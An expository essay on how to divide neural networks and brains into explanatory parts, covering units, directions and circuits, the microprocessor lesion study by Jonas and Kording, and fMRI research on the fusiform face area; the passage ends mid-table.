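# How to divide a neural network into parts: function, representation and distributed storage

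## What counts as a part of a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It computes the output in a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers that control these steps by adjusting them automatically over many examples until the outputs are good. Engineers design the training procedure and the general layout of the network, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that in almost all cases they do not understand how the finished network does its task.

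Mechanistic interpretability studies the methods that neural networks use to produce their outputs. Before researchers can say what each part of a network does, they have to decide what the parts are, a problem that neuroscientists also face with the brain. A decomposition divides a system into parts so that the parts and their interactions explain what the whole does. The visible parts of a car engine work well enough for this, because a fuel pump pumps fuel and does little else. Networks have visible parts too, but these often don't match the operations the network performs or the information it stores.

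### Units, activations and weights

The smallest element of a network is a unit, which many researchers call a neuron after the brain cells that inspired it. On any given input each unit takes a value, its activation. In the commonest design a unit multiplies the activations of earlier units by learned numbers, its weights, adds up the products and a constant c, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

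y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c)

A common choice of f returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. The network needs a nonlinear f, because otherwise any number of steps in a row would be equivalent to a single linear step. Activations change with the input, while the weights (also called parameters) stay fixed after training.

Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the output of the one before as its input. A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector, which can be pictured as a point in the layer's activation space, a space with one axis for each unit. A layer of a thousand units therefore has a thousand-dimensional activation space, and each input to the network produces a point in it. The weights between two layers form a matrix, a table with a row for each receiving unit and a column for each sending unit.

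The transformer, the dominant design for language models, cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector for each position in the text. Each layer typically contains a multi-layer perceptron, which is a block of ordinary units, and an attention block, which moves information between positions. The attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes a weight for every position it may draw on, then brings over a weighted mixture of their information. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats each head as an independent operation that adds its result to the residual stream, a running total from which later layers take their input.

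A network's input-output function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the whole network computes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a common reason for looking inside networks, which is that many different procedures can yield the same function. A complete record of a network's inputs and outputs would therefore leave open how it computes one from the other.

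### Why an explanation needs parts

Anyone with a network's weights and formulas can compute every activation on every input, but this description has as many terms as the network has numbers, and nobody can follow it. Sharkey and colleagues compare the task of understanding a network to reverse engineering a machine or a piece of software. The steps are to break the object into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test those hypotheses. A bad test result may mean that the hypotheses were wrong or that the object was divided into the wrong parts.

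Philosophers of science have worked out what such an account has to contain. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of their examples is chemical signalling between nerve cells. The first cell releases molecules of neurotransmitter, which diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The entities here are the molecules and receptors, and the activities are diffusing and binding. Organisation matters too, because diffusion would achieve nothing if the cells were far apart. In a diagram of a mechanism such as A → B → C, much of the explanation is in the arrows, so it is incomplete if nobody can say what happens at one of them. Machamer and colleagues confined their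 account to molecular biology and neurobiology, but Williams and colleagues hold that interpretability researchers want the same sort of explanation. One practical reason they give is that knowing which components produce a behaviour also helps show where to intervene to change it.

Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* distinguishes decomposition, which is telling a system's components apart, from localisation, which is assigning particular functions to particular structures. A researcher may, for example, have good evidence that a system stores a running total without knowing where, and may be wrong to assume that the total is stored in one place.

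Studying parts one at a time is useful only if they are fairly independent of one another. Herbert Simon, the economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions within its parts are stronger than the interactions between them. His example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room nearly even out after a few hours, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at almost one temperature. Each room settles almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run affects its neighbours only through its average temperature. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to track the building's temperature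 over the long run.

The same idea can be written as a matrix, where the entry rᵢⱼ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is below some small number ε. The investigator chooses how small ε must be, so near-decomposability comes in degrees.

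Independence of this kind saves an enormous amount of work. Simon also described a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief trying combinations blindly would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ tries on average, half of the 100¹⁰ possible combinations. If each dial clicks audibly at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one by one, which takes about 500 tries on average. People who study a network hope to find parts that, like these dials, they can examine separately instead of in every combination.

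Nothing guarantees that a trained network has separable parts. Simon expected hierarchy in nature mainly because complex things arise much faster out of stable intermediate forms, and it is far from clear that this reasoning applies to a network whose weights all change together during training. He also recognized that systems without such structure may exist but escape our understanding, because describing them would involve too many interactions to keep track of. The "holists" whom Burnston discusses in *Getting over Atomism* go further. They hold that complex systems are sensitive to context and dependent on the whole network, and that decomposition therefore fails for them, as does mechanistic explanation. Burnston replies that these properties rule out only one notion of decomposition, "atomism".

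### The candidates

Mueller and colleagues surveyed the elements that researchers identify as causes of a network's behaviour. The table follows their list and adds circuits and pieces of weight matrices.

| Candidate part | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Layer or block | All the activations at one stage, as a single vector | Carries many features at once |
| Attention head | One of the parallel operations that move information between positions | Has a many-dimensional output and usually several roles |
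| Unit | A single activation | Often responds to unrelated kinds of input |
| Group of units | A chosen set of activations | n units form 2ⁿ possible groups |
| Direction | A weighted sum of activations | There are infinitely many |
| Subspace | Several directions taken together | Usually harder to find than a single direction |
| Non-linear feature | A curved arrangement, such as a circle for the days of the week | Few methods look for it |
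| Circuit | Some of the network's nodes with the connections among them | Only as clear as its nodes |
| Piece of a weight matrix | A simple part of a learned transformation | A matrix splits into pieces in many ways |

Single units are the natural place to start, because the network is already divided into them and a researcher can examine every one. Some units have a clear role. Mueller and colleagues cite a study of an image-generating network in which researchers found units responsible for trees or for windows, and confirmed their role by switching the units off or on. More often a unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several kinds of input with nothing evident in common. For example, a unit might respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, and no sensible label would fit it. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers have found such mixed responses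 in biological neurons as well as in artificial ones.

Choosing larger visible parts does not solve the problem. Grouping polysemantic units may only add more unrelated material. Attention heads are nearly always polysemantic too, and they also complicate ablation, the removal or silencing of a part to see what changes. When a researcher ablates one head, others may compensate, making an important head look dispensable. Whole layers are few enough to test with even the slowest methods, but a researcher who knows that a layer contains some information still knows little about how the network encodes or uses it. A single layer may also be too small a part, since some representations appear to span several layers.

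For these reasons much recent work has turned to directions. A direction assigns a coefficient to each unit and adds up the results,

d = αx₁ + βx₂ + …

and a single unit is just the special case in which one coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0. Mueller and colleagues point out that the coefficients do not belong to the original network. The researcher has to find them, usually by training an additional model, and errors in that process can pass for facts about the network.

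A circuit includes connections as well as nodes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) represents a network as a graph, with a set V of units and a set E of weighted connections, and defines a circuit as a subgraph that carries out a coherent computation. It also describes circuits as features linked by weights, which shows how much a circuit depends on the earlier choice of nodes.

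A more basic objection applies to every candidate that consists of activations. Sharkey and colleagues observe that activations are what a network's mechanisms work on, while the weights, together with the non-linear functions and the rest of the architecture, implement those mechanisms. By this reasoning, we should divide the weight matrices instead. The simplest possible piece is a rank-one matrix, which responds to only one direction in its input and produces output along only one direction.

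### Two quantities in two units

A very small case shows why the choice matters. Suppose that a network has to keep track of two quantities, a and b, and that its two units hold

x₁ = a + b and x₂ = a − b.

Both quantities can be recovered exactly, because a is half the sum of the two activations and b is half their difference. For example, when a = 3 and b = 1, the state is (4, 2).

Silencing the first unit changes the state to (0, 2), which the same rules decode as a = 1 and b = −1. Silencing the second unit instead gives (4, 0), which decodes as a = 2 and b = 2. Either ablation damages both quantities. Mueller and colleagues would express this damage as an indirect effect, the change in a measured output caused by intervening on a part. For the first unit, the indirect effect is 3 − 1 = 2 on the decoded value of a and 1 − (−1) = 2 on that of b. Someone who knew only these figures could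 easily conclude that the network does not keep a and b separate.

It does keep them apart, along directions other than the axes. Written as vectors, the state is

(4, 2) = 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1).

The amount of (1, 1) in the state is a, and the amount of (1, −1) is b. Removing the (1, 1) part leaves (1, −1), which decodes to a = 0 and b = 1, so the ablation removes a without changing b. This encoding is a minimal example of a distributed representation, in which many units jointly encode each item and each unit helps to encode many items. It is an easy case because two perpendicular directions fit into two dimensions. In superposition, a network encodes more features than it has units, and the directions interfere.

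Whether a system looks nearly decomposable depends on the variables used to describe it. Suppose the next layer keeps a and discards b, so that the two quantities do not interact. In terms of the units, each new activation is half of x₁ plus half of x₂, which takes the state from (4, 2) to (3, 3). Every entry of the weight matrix is ½, so each unit depends equally on both units, and a researcher looking for weakly connected blocks among them would find none. Yet the matrix has rank one, because it responds only to the component of its input along (1, 1) and produces its output along the same direction.

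The example specified a and b at the start, but the activations alone give no reason to prefer them to x₁ and x₂, or to countless other pairs of combinations that would recover the state equally well. The reason to prefer a and b here is that the next layer keeps one and drops the other. If the task had required the sum a + b, the first unit would have been a good part. Cases like this contribute to a wider dispute about whether a network has one correct decomposition.

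### Dividing by operation and dividing by information

A functional decomposition divides a system by the operations that its parts perform. For the two-unit network, it would list an operation that preserves one quantity and deletes another. A representational decomposition divides a system by the information that parts of its state carry. For the same network, it would list the part of the state that carries *a* and the part that carries *b*. Simon made a related distinction between describing states and describing processes. For example, a circle can be described as a state, "All the points at a given distance from a centre", or as the process of holding one arm of a compass still and swinging the other round.

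Each division leaves something out. Machamer and colleagues argue that a mechanism needs both entities and activities, because every activity is carried out by some entity and entities do nothing without activities. A complete catalogue of the information in a network's state would not explain how one state leads to the next, and a list of operations explains little unless we also know what they operate on.

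A computational motif is an operation that recurs across tasks, inputs or networks, such as holding an angle in memory. A representational motif is a recurring way of representing information in activations, such as one direction per concept or a circle for a cyclic quantity. The two can vary independently. For example, two networks might both hold an angle in memory, one by activating one of many units arranged in a ring and the other by storing the angle's sine and cosine as the values of two units.

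Authors use the word "motif" in different senses. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use it for both features and circuits that recur across tasks and models. They tie the term to the universality hypothesis, the conjecture that different networks tend to learn similar features and circuits. Neuroscientists use "circuit motif" for a repeated pattern of wiring, which is not by itself evidence of a repeated operation. Two authors who both report a shared motif may therefore have found different things.

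The word "feature" is even more ambiguous. Williams and colleagues complain that researchers apply it both to something inside the network, such as a unit or a direction, and to a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that represents something and affects other internal states, from its content, which is what that state represents. In the two-unit network, the direction (1, 1) is a vehicle and the quantity a is its content. From here on, "feature" means the property, and the feature's vehicle is the direction or pattern that encodes it.

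Questions about content need different evidence from questions about vehicles. Whether a language model has information about objects in the world, or only about how words go together, is a question about content. Researchers can also ask what form the vehicles take and when a vehicle is a single unit. Finding that a vehicle is a direction does not show what the direction represents, because one direction may correlate with several properties at once.

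Correlation is also not enough for representation in a stricter sense. Machine learning researchers often call any intermediate pattern of activations a representation, but Williams and colleagues use the word only for internal components whose function is to encode information about something external and so to guide behaviour. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but Mueller and colleagues warn that the network may not use it.

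In work on the brain, the philosopher David Barack and the neuroscientist John Krakauer set a still stricter standard. They require that a representation be able to occur without its usual cause. For example, neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a visual area, respond to pictures of aeroplanes. By this standard, their activity counts as representing aeroplanes only if it also appears when the person plans or remembers a flight.

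### Connected cells or representational spaces

Barack and Krakauer contrast two styles of explanation in neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing the connections between nerve cells. On this view, cognition consists of individual neurons performing operations on signals and passing the results along specific connections. The Hopfieldian view is named after John Hopfield, whose model networks store memories in the joint state of many units. On this view, the basic items are representational spaces, and computation is movement within a space or transformation of one space into another. Neurons and their connections explain cognition only indirectly, by making the space possible, much as the molecular structure of glass explains why a window broke by explaining why it was brittle.

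A well-studied experiment on monkeys shows the difference between the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views. The monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which drift together while the rest move at random, and reports the direction of drift with an eye movement. In the Sherringtonian account, neurons in a visual area called MT respond to motion in particular directions and send signals to a second area, LIP. Neurons there add up the evidence over time, and when the total for one direction reaches a threshold, the eyes move. This mechanism is clear and gives every node an operation. But many individual LIP neurons do not add up evidence, although the pattern emerges from their combined activity. A Hopfieldian treats the activity of the whole population as a point in a space. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex during a similar task, the point moves along one axis that corresponds to the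 strength of the motion and another that corresponds to the choice.

That evidence does not refute the Sherringtonian view, which can accept population codes as long as each neuron has a definite role in producing them. A memory experiment is harder to reconcile with this view, because it linked performance to the number of independent dimensions along which neural activity varied, a property of the population rather than of any single neuron. Monkeys saw two pictures in turn and later had to recognise the sequence or pick the pictures out from others. Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex varied along fewer dimensions on error trials than on correct ones, and the difference disappeared when the analysis excluded the neurons' non-linear responses to combinations of conditions.

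Grid cells, by contrast, seem to count against the Hopfieldian view. These neurons fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves about, and each looks like a single cell with a definite content and use. Hopfieldians answer that learning a suitable space for representing position would produce grid cells as a by-product, and they can point to trained artificial networks in which such cells develop. The answer is reasonable, but defenders of either view could explain most awkward findings in a similar way, so the dispute is hard to settle with single examples.

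The contrast between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views is different from the one between functional and representational decomposition. Both views include operations and information, but they differ over where these reside. When the two-unit network goes from (4, 2) to (3, 3), a Sherringtonian would say that each unit averages its two inputs, and a Hopfieldian would say that the state moves onto the line where x₁ equals x₂. Both descriptions are accurate. The Hopfieldian one immediately shows what happened to b, while the Sherringtonian one gives the weights needed to build the network.

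Neuroscientists have not agreed on how to combine the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views. Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) addressed the question in *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, written for a workshop in which Barack and Krakauer took part. The paper lists what the Hopfieldian approach had yet to incorporate: the different jobs of different cell types, the reasons single cells come to have tidy responses, and the circuits that give rise to representational spaces. It leaves open whether one view should absorb the other or the two should remain separate and complementary.

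## A microprocessor whose parts are known

Neuroscientists can seldom check a proposed division of the brain, because nobody has an independent list of its parts. Engineers have such a list for a computer chip, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a chip as if its design were unknown. They recorded its activity, damaged it piece by piece and applied standard neuroscience methods to the data. They then compared the results with the design, which served as ground truth (independent knowledge of a system's real parts).

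The chip was the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, an Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the wiring between its 3,510 transistors, which act as electrically controlled switches. Their simulation of the chip is accurate enough to run the original games. It gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at each moment, which is more complete data than any neuroscientist has for a brain.

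### The known design

The processor repeats a short cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder converts the instruction into signals that switch other parts on or off. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the signals connect two registers, which each store one byte, to the arithmetic logic unit. This unit adds the numbers, and the result goes to a register or back to memory. A clock with two alternating phases keeps the steps in order.

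Each of these parts has parts of its own. The arithmetic logic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which is made of one-bit adders, and each of those is made of logic gates with a few transistors each. A one-bit adder works like one column of a sum on paper. Given 1 and 1, it outputs 0 and carries 1 to the next column. Engineers can say how each module's output depends on its input and which area of the silicon the module occupies. This description is a functional decomposition, and Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether neuroscience methods would lead towards it.

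Each game is a list of instructions in memory, and all games use the same registers and the same adder, so no module in the design is specific to one game.

Jonas and Kording chose the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each. The recordings cover only the games starting up, because the simulator ran too slowly for anyone to play them and the hardware that handles a player's input had not yet been reconstructed.

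### The wiring diagram

Jonas and Kording used an algorithm they had developed for brain wiring to sort the transistors around three of the registers into types by their connections. The types made some sense. One contained transistors that hold a stored value, two contained mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa, and another controlled the registers' access to a shared data line. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflect each transistor's position in the circuit. The complete wiring diagram made the simulation possible, but the algorithm's groups did not explain how the processor carries out an instruction.

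### Transistors that only one game needs

Jonas and Kording then damaged every transistor in turn and recorded whether each game still got far enough to draw its first frame.

| Games that failed | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 44.6% |
| One | 186 | 5.3% |
| Two | 200 | 5.7% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44.4% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

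The chip's transistors carry out simple functions, such as those of an adder, that are not specific to any one game. Jonas and Kording therefore call the finding that some transistors are specialised for Donkey Kong "grossly misleading". A neuroscientist who found 186 brain cells that were each necessary for just one behaviour might well reason the same way and conclude that those cells were specialised for it.

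A made-up case shows how the mistake arises. Suppose that only Donkey Kong happens to subtract during start-up. Damage to the subtraction circuit would then stop Donkey Kong and spare the other two games, although the circuit would subtract for any program. If N(g) stands for the set of transistors that game g needs, the apparent Donkey Kong transistors are

N(Donkey Kong) − [N(Space Invaders) ∪ N(Pitfall)],

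that is, those that Donkey Kong needs and neither of the others does. Adding a fourth game to the comparison can only shrink this set. Its membership therefore depends on which other games the researcher happened to include, whereas what a transistor does in the circuit stays the same. Neuro4ML, an online course, adds that even the same three games might turn out to need these transistors if the test went beyond start-up.

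The results also depend on how Jonas and Kording damaged the transistors. They describe the damage as removal, but they actually forced each transistor permanently on. A transistor stuck on could corrupt a shared data line and stop a game that never uses that transistor, while one that should stay on throughout start-up would look dispensable. The counts therefore measure the effect of one particular fault, which is not quite the same as how many transistors each game needs.

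*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes interventions on single components as the usual way to test whether a component of a brain or artificial network is necessary for a function. A selective lesion can show that a behaviour fails when a certain part is damaged under certain conditions. Before calling that part dedicated to the behaviour, a researcher also has to know what operation it performs and whether other behaviours use that operation. Even a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs only one task and damage to another impairs only a second, would not show that either part is dedicated to its task, since two games could each depend on a different general-purpose circuit.

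### Tuning and correlation

A tuning curve plots how strongly a neuron responds to different values of some property, such as the brightness of an image. Jonas and Kording counted each transistor's switch from off to on as a "spike", and plotted its activity over the previous 100 time steps against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A small number of transistors had strong tuning, and some of their curves had a single clean peak. Yet none of the five transistors they showed is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game, because a transistor that is busy while the screen is bright will seem to respond to brightness.

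The same problem arises in artificial neural networks. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* (2024) describes work by the computational neuroscientist Grace Lindsay and her colleagues on a network trained to recognise images. Some of its units responded only when certain objects were present. The team traced the flow of information through the network and found that these units had nothing to do with its overall ability to identify things.

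Jonas and Kording also looked for coordination between transistors. In a random sample of 64 from Space Invaders, most pairs had very weak correlations, as if each transistor were switching independently. But a model of independent transistors badly mispredicted how often many of them would switch together. The arithmetic explains how both can be true. If n transistors have equal variance v and an average pairwise correlation r, the variance of their total activity is

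nv × [1 + (n − 1)r].

With n = 64 and r = 0.05, this is more than four times the variance that independence would give. Researchers have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong collective correlation in real neurons, and have often hoped to use it to learn how the neurons interact. The chip produces much the same pattern with very simple interactions between its transistors, so we can infer little from the pattern about what a system computes.

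### Influence between regions

Brain scanners and many electrodes pick up the combined activity of a region instead of single cells. Jonas and Kording imitated this by averaging the switching of nearby transistors. The averages had rhythms that differed between regions of the chip and closely resembled brain recordings. These rhythms are by-products of the chip's computation and reveal little about how information flows through it.

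They then used the regional averages to estimate which regions influence which, with a method called Granger causality. The method compares two predictions of a region's activity Y at time t:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₖY(t−k) + error

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₖY(t−k) + b₁X(t−1) + … + bₖX(t−k) + error

The coefficients are fitted separately in each case. If adding the history of another region X improves the prediction, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. Jonas and Kording used a version that also accounts for the other regions' histories, and they set k to 20.

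The method correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which is the register that holds results of arithmetic, and that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero. But it also found communication between two parts of the decoder during Donkey Kong, although they work independently, and it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers during Pitfall. Two regions that follow a common signal with different delays can help predict each other even if neither influences the other. Without the chip's design, a researcher could not tell which of the inferred influences were real.

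### Six patterns of activity

The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors at once. Jonas and Kording arranged their activity in a table X, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, and approximated it as a product of two smaller tables without negative entries:

X ≈ WH

W lists how much each transistor takes part in each of six patterns, and H lists how strong each pattern is over time. Each pattern is a direction in the chip's activation space, so this is a representational decomposition like those researchers apply to neural networks.

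This analysis recovered more real structure than any of the others. Two patterns closely followed the two phases of the clock, and another followed the signal that switches the processor between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording recognised these signals only because they could compare the six patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. They presented especially interpretable matches from the 150 possible pairings, and they had chosen the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. A neuroscientist studying an unfamiliar brain area has no such list of known signals, and finding a clock would not explain which operations it times.

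Jonas and Kording note that the method combines patterns linearly, although transistors behave non-linearly, and that it produces a flat list of patterns, although the chip is organised as a hierarchy. They add that it could miss any computation that the games do not perform while starting up.

### Is a chip a fair test?

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). Brains have spare circuits that can take over when others fail, and their connections change as they learn. A chip runs many different programs on fixed hardware, but in the brain, Sejnowski said, "the software is the hardware". In *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, the neuroscientist who writes as vigji adds that engineers designed each level of a computer so that people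 working on other levels could ignore its details, and that the transistors' designers were not thinking about video games. Learning and development instead gradually adjust a whole brain or neural network to suit its task. vigji argues that this ties its parts more closely to things in the world, which is why neuroscience methods have found far more interpretable structure in brains and language models than in the chip.

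Jonas and Kording agree that researchers should be cautious about generalising from chips to brains, but they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of transistor, behaves the same way every time and allows any experiment. Like a brain, it consists of many simple units in somewhat specialised modules, and it can store information and route it flexibly. They see little reason to expect the same methods to give more meaningful results on a brain.

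Sejnowski's distinction between software and hardware weakens the lesion result as evidence about brains. The chip could not have contained a Donkey Kong part, since the game was in memory. A trained network stores what it has learned in its own weights, so it might contain a part for one task. But finding a lesion that disrupts only one task is not enough to show that such a part exists, because a trained network may also reuse a general operation in several tasks. Finding a lot of interpretable structure does not show that the methods are reliable either, since the chip's tuning curves were easy to interpret but the interpretation was wrong.

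Success may also mean something different for a brain than for a chip. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* (2022) that the idea of explaining the brain at distinct levels depends on an analogy with engineered objects. If brains lack the chip's neat hierarchy, a method could fail to recover that hierarchy in a chip and still be useful for brains, but it would have to be judged by some other standard.

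The choice of behaviours is a more practical weakness. Starting up three games uses only a narrow range of the chip's abilities, and each startup involves many operations at once. Jonas and Kording accept this, and say that lesions would have been more informative with a program that repeated a single arithmetic operation. They could in principle have written one, but chose not to because neuroscientists can rarely get an animal to perform one computation in isolation.

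They also describe their use of the methods as "naïve", and acknowledge that a theory would have helped. Someone who suspected that the chip contained adders could have looked for them. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests a more active approach, in which the researcher sets the inputs of a small circuit, watches its outputs, and works up from transistors to gates to adders. This would probably work on a chip if the researcher could find the boundaries of each module. A one-bit adder has three inputs, counting the carry, so there are only eight cases to test. An adder for whole bytes has 17 inputs and 131,072 cases, which a simulator could still manage, but testing every state of the whole chip would be hopeless. Benster notes that nobody knows whether the brain has modules that would allow the same strategy.

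### Testing methods on systems that can be checked

Jonas and Kording propose that researchers test their methods on systems with known parts before trusting them on a brain. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees that the methods need testing but prefers trained networks to chips. Such networks share more of their basic workings with brains, and researchers can record and alter every unit. Lindsay and the computer scientist David Bau later made the same case in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023).

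Trained networks usually come without a known list of parts, which Lindsay considers an advantage for testing methods. Researchers who know the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing, and simple test systems favour methods that find the simple mechanisms people already expect. She proposes to grade a method by what its results make possible, rather than by whether they match a known answer. The grades rise from results that nobody can interpret, to results that offer some intuition, to results clear enough to suggest a new experiment, to results whose experiment confirms the original idea.

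One of Lindsay's examples is a network that identifies handwritten digits despite various kinds of visual noise. A method might separate the network's activity into components associated with the digit and components associated with the noise. If that separation is correct, deleting the noise components should improve the network's accuracy. Lindsay offers this as a plan for future tests and reports no results.

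An experiment can confirm a label that is wrong. The label "Donkey Kong transistor" correctly predicts that damaging the transistor will stop Donkey Kong and spare the other two games, and anyone who repeats the experiment will confirm it. An experiment exposes the error only if it distinguishes the label from a rival, for instance by running an unrelated program that uses the same instruction. Comparing the label with the chip's known design would expose the error at once. But a method that succeeds on a chip may still fail on a network with a very different organisation, so experiments and comparisons with a known design complement each other.

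Other researchers have studied lesions. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) damaged every unit and connection of a small network that played an arcade game, and compared single lesions with simultaneous lesions of several elements. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* (2024) tested four methods for inferring a brain region's contribution from the effects of damage, using 41 simulated cases that involved one region and 50 that involved two.

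One of those four methods uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among the members of a team. As *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* defines it, the contribution of part i to a group S is

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S),

where v is how well the system performs with only that group intact. The Shapley value averages this contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose that either of two units is enough for a task. Removing one of them from the intact network changes nothing, so single lesions suggest that neither matters. With the Shapley value, each unit contributes 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, and so receives a value of ½. The calculation corrects for redundancy, but it still measures how much a part contributes to a chosen task. Applied to the chip, it could give a transistor in the adder a share of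 the credit for Donkey Kong without identifying the adder.

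## Face recognition in the brain: a region or a distributed pattern

Cognitive scientists often divide a mental ability into simpler abilities before looking for the places in the brain that provide them. Face recognition is one of the best-studied examples. Brain imaging has revealed a small region that responds mainly to faces. It has also revealed information about faces and other objects spread over a much larger area. Researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about which finding is the better guide to dividing the brain into parts.

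### Dividing an ability before locating it

In the 1970s the philosopher Robert Cummins called this way of dividing an ability functional analysis. A researcher explains an ability by breaking it into simpler abilities and showing how using them in an organised way amounts to using the original one. Recognising a friend, for instance, might consist of noticing a face, describing its shape independently of the lighting, comparing the description with remembered faces, and recalling facts about the best match. The researcher can divide each step again until the steps are simple enough for a known mechanism to carry out.

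This analysis divides face recognition into steps but leaves open where in the brain each step happens. In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, it is a decomposition without a localisation. The comparison step might have its own region, share one with the comparison of cars, or depend on neurons scattered across the cortex.

Jerry Fodor's 1983 theory of mental modules makes stronger claims about the parts. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) summarises a Fodor module as hard-wired, innate and informationally encapsulated, which means that it cannot draw on what the rest of the mind knows. Some visual illusions, for example, persist even when the viewer knows the truth. But the psychologist Max Coltheart's definition of a module requires none of these properties. Someone who claims that the brain has a face module may therefore mean only that some part of it specialises in faces,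 which could be true even if the specialisation is learned.

### A region that responds to faces

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing very many neurons. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, used fMRI to compare responses to faces and to assorted common objects. In 12 of 15 subjects, they found an area that was significantly more active for faces. It lies in the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, and became known as the fusiform face area.

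The researchers located the area separately in each person and then ran new tests inside it. It responded more to faces than to houses or human hands, so the original result was not just a response to any set of images from a single category or to any body part. Kanwisher (2017), in *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led*, considers this method, the functional localizer, more influential than the particular findings. It lets researchers test the same functional region in different people even though its position varies.

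The boundaries of such a region depend on the comparison that defines it. McCarthy, Puce and colleagues (1997), in *Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus*, showed people flowers as well as faces. Flowers activated the fusiform gyrus on both sides when they appeared among meaningless images, but not among other objects. Faces and flowers activated large, partly overlapping regions, but only a smaller region, mostly on the right, responded specifically to faces.

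Imaging alone cannot show that people need the region to see faces. Some patients with damage to this part of the brain have prosopagnosia, an inability to recognise individual faces. But Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues (2014) point out in *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus* that such damage often extends beyond the fusiform gyrus and includes the fibres that connect brain areas. It is therefore imprecise evidence about any one region.

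Electrical stimulation is more precise. In *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*, Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012) studied a patient who already had electrodes on the surface of the brain. Stimulating face-selective sites distorted the faces the patient saw. Faces looked normal during sham stimulation and when the current went to a nearby pair of electrodes that were not face-selective.

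*Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* reports a larger set of tests, with stimulation of 52 fusiform sites, 24 of them face-selective. Faces looked distorted only during real stimulation, and only at some of the face-selective sites. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal because limits on equipment and clinical time prevented a well-controlled experiment. Together, these studies make it likely that parts of the region contribute to seeing faces, although stimulating a face-selective site does not always change how faces look.

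### Information outside the peak

In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001), Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues asked how much information the surrounding cortex carries. Six people looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense pictures during fMRI. Haxby and colleagues recorded the pattern of responses across many voxels instead of looking only for the strongest response.

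They split each person's data into odd and even runs. They counted a comparison as correct if the pattern for chairs in the odd runs correlated more strongly with the pattern for chairs in the even runs than with the pattern for shoes. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Voxels in the analysis | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|
| All voxels whose responses differed between categories | 96% |
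| The same, without those that responded most to either category in the comparison | 94% |
| Only those that responded most to houses | 93% |
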